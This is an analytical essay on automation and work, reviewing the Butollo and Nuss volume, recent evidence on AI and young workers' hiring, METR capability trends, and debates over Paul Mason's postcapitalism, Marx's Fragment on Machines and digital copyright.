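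The forecasters were partly right about where jobs would grow slowly, but people who read their numbers as a forecast of mass unemployment were wrong, at least up to 2021. Frey and Osborne's time frame was "perhaps a decade or two", which runs until 2033, and these follow-ups all end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The OECD study gives only a hint about the quality of jobs. Where the risk of automation was ten percentage points higher, the time people had been with their employer fell by about one month more over the seven years. This fits the slogan about worse jobs, but that time also falls when people leave for better ones.

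Butollo has partly moved away from the slogan. He now expects a lasting shortage of workers, mainly because Germany's labour force will shrink by several million as it ages. Germany already lacks about 80,000 truck drivers, even though their jobs are supposed to be disappearing. He argues that the shortage gives employees more bargaining power than they had during the decades of mass unemployment, and he rejects one-sided accounts of their decline. He worries about overwork, because too few people are left to do the necessary work.

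He also explains why automation has not reduced the total amount of work. His explanation is better than an appeal to history, which he himself says tells us little about the future. He borrows the idea of a rebound effect from ecology. LED lamps can cut the electricity needed for lighting by up to 90%, but people then install more lamps. Similarly, firms that save labour in one place use it in another, on more complicated products, longer supply chains and the upkeep of the automation itself. He attributes this to capitalism's drive to expand, not to the technology. The mechanism is plausible for the past two centuries, but machines may do the additional work too, which is also the objection to his podcast example.

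### Young workers since ChatGPT

Evidence from the period since then is only beginning to appear, and most of it concerns people at the start of their careers. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers in other occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson is one of the two economists whom Butollo and Nuss accused of blaming technology for the effects of politics.

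The 19% is the gap in employment between the exposed group and its peers, not the amount by which the exposed group's employment fell. If both groups had started at 100 and the peers had risen to 110, the exposed group would be at about 89, and nearly half of the gap would come from the peers' growth. Exposure also measures what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers use it for.

The Banque de France reported in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026) that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in the exposed occupations than in others, but the total number of employees has not discernibly dropped. Both can be true because new hires are a small part of any workforce, and a firm that stops recruiting takes years to shrink noticeably.

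By contrast, a Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy alone could produce that pattern. It could also explain part of the American and French results if the exposed occupations are more sensitive to downturns.

Together, the three studies make it likely that AI has begun to keep some young people from getting a first job in the exposed occupations, but not that it has reduced total employment. They can't show whether jobs are becoming fewer or worse, because a graduate who can't get a junior office job and works in a café instead still counts as employed.

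### Which doubts have aged badly

The volume's technical doubts date from 2017 to 2019, and those about software have not held up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

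Wajcman's remark that neural networks don't learn as people do may still be true, but it is no longer a good guide to what they can do at work. The same goes for Coelli and Borland's objection about accountants, which relied on the view that AI could not interpret information. Moody expected weak profits to hold back investment in new technology. That has proved wrong at least for computing, where a few companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Frey and Osborne also got the order of events wrong, expecting low-paid work to go first and creative and scientific occupations to be fairly safe.

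METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for an employer who wants it to do the accounts unsupervised. The tasks also involve no lifting or gripping, so the results neither confirm nor refute what Pfeiffer found in the factories. Wajcman's worry about a handful of corporations has, if anything, become more pressing as their models have improved.

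Better models don't by themselves refute the separate claim that social relations decide what happens to work, and the French figures illustrate that claim. Firms in France seem to be keeping their existing staff while giving fewer permanent contracts to the young. No property of a language model explains why a 24-year-old should bear the loss rather than a colleague of 50. Employment law and the cost of dismissing people explain this much better, but they don't explain why hiring fell most in the occupations whose work AI can do.

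The claim is also hard to test, because its defenders can cite profit as the reason whether a firm automates or not. The most useful evidence would come from comparing countries. Firms in France, Canada and the United States can buy similar models, but they face different wages and labour laws. If employment in the exposed occupations fell by about as much in all three, the social relations that differ between them would matter less than Butollo and Nuss suppose.

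## Why automation does not by itself bring postcapitalism

Butollo and Nuss also reject a more hopeful prediction, that machines will take society beyond capitalism. In his review of their book, Wimmer names Paul Mason as the prominent advocate of this view on the left. Mason argued in *PostCapitalism* (2015) that information technology is making capitalism unworkable and that a different economic order, postcapitalism, is already developing within it.

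### Mason's argument

Mason gave a short version a year later in a speech, published as *Paul Mason delivered this Keynote at Barcelona Initiative for Technological Sovereignty* (2016). He starts from a point the economist Paul Romer made in 1990. A bakery needs more flour and more of a baker's time for every extra loaf, but a software company can make the millionth copy of a program for almost nothing. In a competitive market, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of making one more unit, which for a file is close to zero.

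Suppose a program costs €10 million to write. If anyone may copy it, somebody will soon sell copies for €1 or give them away, and the firm that wrote it will never get its money back. Firms therefore have to stop the copying. According to Mason, they use monopolies and patents, and their governments take action against countries that tolerate copyright theft. He concludes that market relationships are no longer "organic" and have to be "imposed each morning by lawyers and legislators".

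Mason argues that cheap information also lowers the cost of physical things, such as DNA sequencing, and automates work faster than new work appears. He bases the claim about work on Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, which was not a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. He thinks capitalism recovered from earlier upheavals because new industries sold expensive products and paid high wages. This time, he argues, the new products are too cheap for that, so the economy stagnates and fills up with unnecessary jobs. His example is the car wash, which used to be a machine and is now typically five men with rags. This fits poorly with his claim of rapid automation, since workers have replaced a machine. By Marx's rule for buying machines, that happens when their wages are low enough.

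People have begun to produce things together without selling them, such as Wikipedia and the operating system Linux. Mason sees "a fight between network and hierarchy" and concludes that an economy based on information "cannot be a capitalist economy" (quoted in Fuchs's hostile review, *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, 2016).

### The Fragment on Machines

Mason finds support for this in the Fragment on Machines, a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx wrote in 1857–58. The notebooks first appeared in Moscow in 1939–41 and had few readers until the late 1960s. Radical Marxists in Italy took up the Fragment early, and Mason follows later writers in their tradition, such as Antonio Negri.

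In the Fragment, Marx observes that machinery and science are taking over more and more of production, while the worker moves aside to supervise. The creation of wealth then depends less on hours of labour than on society's shared knowledge, which he calls, in English, the "general intellect". Pasquinelli (2019) traces this phrase to the March of Intellect, a British enthusiasm for mass education in the 1820s, whose supporters expected an educated country to see the need for political reform. Marx goes much further, writing that once direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth, labour time can no longer measure it, and "production based upon exchange value collapses".

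For Mason, Wikipedia and technical standards such as wifi are this shared knowledge. In Bellver's *Entrevista a Paul Mason* (2018), an interview for a Spanish journal, he says that in the *Grundrisse* it is technology that destroys capitalism, and that it's as simple as that. In his view, private property cannot contain the knowledge once everyone has it.

Butollo and Nuss object to treating the Fragment as a prophecy of full automation. They point out that Marx never gave it a title, and that he was trying to sum up years of economic study quickly during the world crisis of 1857–58 because he thought a revolution was about to break out. These circumstances are a good reason not to treat the Fragment as his last word, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

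Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, identifies several mistakes in Marx's argument. Marx assumes that machines will go on replacing labour without limit, although his own later rule for buying machines sets a limit. He also doesn't say what he means by wealth. If he means useful things, direct labour was never their only major source, because nature and tools contribute as well. If he means value in his own technical sense, labour is still its source, including the past labour that went into the machines, and labour time still measures it. Even if that measure did fail, Marx doesn't explain why production would then collapse.

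According to Heinrich, Marx corrected all this in *Capital*. In the Fragment, capital seems fatally contradictory because it measures wealth in labour time yet keeps reducing the labour time in each product. In *Capital*, Marx treats this only as a riddle, taken from the eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay: why do capitalists, who care only about exchange value, keep making their products cheaper? Suppose a baker works eight hours and produces the value of her wage in five, leaving three for the owner. If machines make food and clothing a fifth cheaper and her wage falls accordingly, she covers it in four hours and the owner gets four. Each product contains less value, but the owner gets a larger share of her working day.

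This works as long as there are enough bakers. A thousand of them at three hours each produce 3,000 hours of surplus a day. If machines reduce them to a hundred, they can't produce more than 800, even if they live on nothing. Heinrich shows that rising productivity doesn't endanger profits by itself, but his solution fails when hardly anyone is left at work, the case that interests Mason. Within Marx's theory, the crisis of profits that Lange's chapter implies remains.

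Fuchs defends Marx differently. He thinks the passage describes a society in which workers have already taken control of their surplus labour, so labour time stops measuring wealth only after capitalism has ended. Heinrich's reading seems closer to the text. Marx writes there that "capital works to dissolve itself as the form which dominates production", and an early plan for the work lists crises together with the dissolution of the mode of production. If Heinrich is right, Mason has understood the Marx of 1858 fairly well. Mason told Bellver that people spend whole professorships proving *Capital* right and the *Grundrisse* wrong, and that he is on the other side. Quoting the later Marx therefore won't settle whether Mason is right, which depends on what has happened to knowledge and property since Marx wrote.

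### Butollo and Kalff on knowledge, the internet and power

Butollo and Kalff (2017), not Nuss, wrote the fullest reply to Mason from either editor. In *Entsteht der Postkapitalismus im Kapitalismus?*, they ask whether postcapitalism is really emerging within capitalism and go through Mason's argument in three stages.

Mason treats knowledge as a finished product that anybody can pick up, but Butollo and Kalff compare it to a raw material. Somebody has to do basic research and then adapt the results to a particular use, and most people who do this are specialists working for a wage. Volunteers can build Wikipedia article by article, but nanotechnology and mechanical engineering need laboratories and a lot of money. Consistent with this, Fuchs reports that the hours worked in IT and other information services in Germany rose by about 40%, from 765 million in 2000 to 1.069 billion in 2010.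 Butollo and Kalff add that capitalists look for more labour to employ, in low-wage countries or in care work, instead of trying to get rid of it. The number of wage earners worldwide grew from at most two billion in 1980 to more than three billion in 2008.

Those figures are evidence against the idea that labour was already disappearing when Mason wrote. They are weaker evidence about today, because language models now do some of the work of adapting general knowledge to particular uses. But a few companies own the best of these models, so this change does little to make knowledge free in Mason's sense.

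Mason regards the internet as a space outside the market. Butollo and Kalff reply that most contributions to Wikipedia come from North America and Europe and that lobbyists work on its articles. Google and Apple set the terms on which programmers can sell apps, and streaming services have been fairly successful against film and music piracy. Airbnb and Uber describe what they do as sharing, but they take a cut of what other people earn with their own flats and cars. The volunteers who write free software still have to pay rent. Mason would accept some of this, since he himself attacks Uber and Airbnb as businesses that extract rent. The point about the volunteers is a bigger problem for him, because it means that the free sector depends on wages earned in the market.

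Their last and most serious argument is about strategy. Mason wants the state to break up or nationalise monopolies, bring finance under public control and introduce a basic income. Butollo and Kalff object that he never examines who has power within the state or how the owners would resist. Class conflict plays no part in his plan. The agent of change is "networked humanity", in which any bartender with basic schooling and a smartphone can become a universally educated person. Butollo and Kalff also expect a basic income to become a wage subsidy, with employers paying less because the state already covers part of the cost of living. This is plausible for a small payment. A payment large enough to live on would let people refuse bad jobs, which ought to push wages up, but employers would also fight it hardest.

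Mason's plan for the transition also has a funding problem. It depends on taxing the market sector, which the plan is meant to shrink. Mason admits this, and told Bellver that at some point the market will be too small to support the state. The rest of the transition would then have to happen very fast and rely on a great deal of unpaid work.

Butollo and Kalff praise him for noticing that the left has no concrete path out of capitalism, and they agree that conflict has to extend beyond the workplace. They propose linking disputes over pay and hours with disputes over housing, land and other things that people want to keep out of the market. Someone with a secure wage and a free evening is better able to run a community project.

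### How a free copy stays a commodity

Nuss's contribution to this dispute comes from her work on copyright, most of which predates Mason's book. In *Download ist Diebstahl?* (2002), she describes three ways companies and governments try to make streams of data function as property. Legislators make it a crime to get round copy protection. Engineers build systems that control how many copies a buyer can make. Lobbyists teach the public that copying is theft, because a law against something everyone does at home is hard to enforce.

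A decade later, Nuss's *Contested copyright* explains why so much effort is necessary. A product is a commodity only if people can't get the same thing for free. Listening to a song doesn't use it up, so the seller grants a right to use it and keeps the ownership. She thinks activists are right to call this "artificial scarcity" but wrong to think it is unique to information. Concert staff search bags for drinks people have brought, and producers destroy food to keep prices up while people starve. According to *Kalkulierte Originalität*, she accuses such critics of treating immaterial production as a separate realm, which is close to her argument in *Copyright & Copyriot*.

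This is the real difference between Nuss and Mason, although she was writing about net activists, not him. Mason sees it as a sign of decay that lawyers constantly have to impose the market. On Nuss's account, they have always done so. The German civil code gives the owner of a thing the right to exclude everyone else from it, and without that right a bakery couldn't charge for bread either. Her argument is stronger in principle.

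 Guarding a file does cost far more than guarding a shop. Nuss herself wrote that digital property "remains precarious".

Under a licence, a customer pays for permission to run the program that cost €10 million to write, and may not pass it on. If 10,000 firms each pay €300 a year, the owner takes in €3 million a year and recovers that cost in less than four years. Copying is as cheap as before, but the price no longer depends on it. The licence's weak point is that each customer has a copy and could pass it on anyway. In 2002 Nuss reported doubts that copy protection could ever work, because a computer has to decrypt a file before anyone can use it.

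A company that sells access to an AI model can avoid this problem by withholding the weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Customers send questions to the company's computers and can copy the answers as often as they like, but they never receive the model itself. Each answer also takes electricity and computing power, so the cost of producing one more is low but not zero.

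Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China, publish the weights of their models. Anyone with enough computers can then offer these models, and competition pushes the price of an answer towards the cost of producing it, much as Mason would expect. But nobody can copy a data centre the way they can copy weights, so its owner can still charge for its use.

Nuss doubted that free software could spread from its own sector to the rest of the economy. She wrote that it was a historical accident that cheap computers had put means of production into the hands of ordinary users, and that a single sector can't leave the market on its own. She quoted a campaign by creative workers who do their work out of love but still need money to buy groceries.

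### AI and planning in the volume

The title of Timo Daum's chapter in Butollo and Nuss, "Artificial Intelligence as the Latest Machine of Digital Capitalism – For Now", places AI in a series of capitalist machines, and the words "For Now" allow for a different future. Withheld model weights certainly belong in that series.

Georg Jochum and Simon Schaupp take up such a future in "Forces and Relations of Control", a title that adapts Marx's forces and relations of production. Their interest in democratic planning shows that the volume does not reject technology's potential. A large retailer already uses software to forecast demand and direct its suppliers. Such software could serve goals the public had voted on, but only if someone other than the shareholders controlled it.

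Mason is more sceptical about planning. He told Bellver that transport and housing are easy enough to plan, but an economy with 300 kinds of sports shoe is not. He would rather have computers model a few options, such as a Madrid with hardly any private cars, and let citizens choose.

### Is Mason a determinist?

Fuchs accuses Mason of believing that information technology must bring capitalism down, and some of Mason's statements support the charge. In Barcelona he said that the technology itself was "in revolt" against monopolised intellectual property, which is a clear case of the technology fetish. He also told Bellver that the transition to postcapitalism is an objective process and not a triumph of the will.

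But he told the Austrian magazine Kontrast that information technology will not kill capitalism but only prevents it from developing in the usual way, and that people must fight politically for anything better. In the Barcelona speech he warned that the alternative could be a stagnant "neo-feudalism". His later demands, in Social Europe's *To the postcapitalist city … via Amsterdam circa 1619*, include breaking up the giant technology companies. Even his history of innovation gives workers a large role, since he thinks their struggles forced capitalists to adopt new technology.

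The charge therefore holds for only half of Mason's theory, because he is a determinist about the decline of capitalism, which he derives from the price of copying, but not about what replaces it. The determinist half has also fared worse. In Huck's *Can young, smartphone-wielding revolutionaries build a…*, he said that monopolies "always fall apart", yet Apple made a profit of $44.5 billion in the year his book came out, and technology companies have since found a new product, AI, that is expensive enough to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. Mason could answer that this boom has not produced the broad, well-paid employment of earlier ones, and that he allowed most of a century for the transition. With that much time, hardly any evidence from one decade could prove him wrong.

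### Who would bring the change about?

If technology won't end capitalism by itself, people have to do it, so Wimmer's complaint that the book doesn't explain how workers might organise is serious. He thinks the contributors rely too much on Marx's economic writings, and he wishes they had used the journalism in which Marx intervened in the conflicts of his time.

The book's editors criticise others for making politics an afterthought to technology, so the reply that a book about what machines do to work needn't also advise trade unions is weaker here than it would be for most books. Butollo and Kalff's proposal to connect workplace disputes with disputes over housing and land is a partial answer, though they don't say which organisations would connect them. Mason is more specific. He wants a one-paragraph law that would let any workforce run its business as a cooperative if it wishes, and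 he was trying to persuade the British Labour Party to adopt new forms of ownership.
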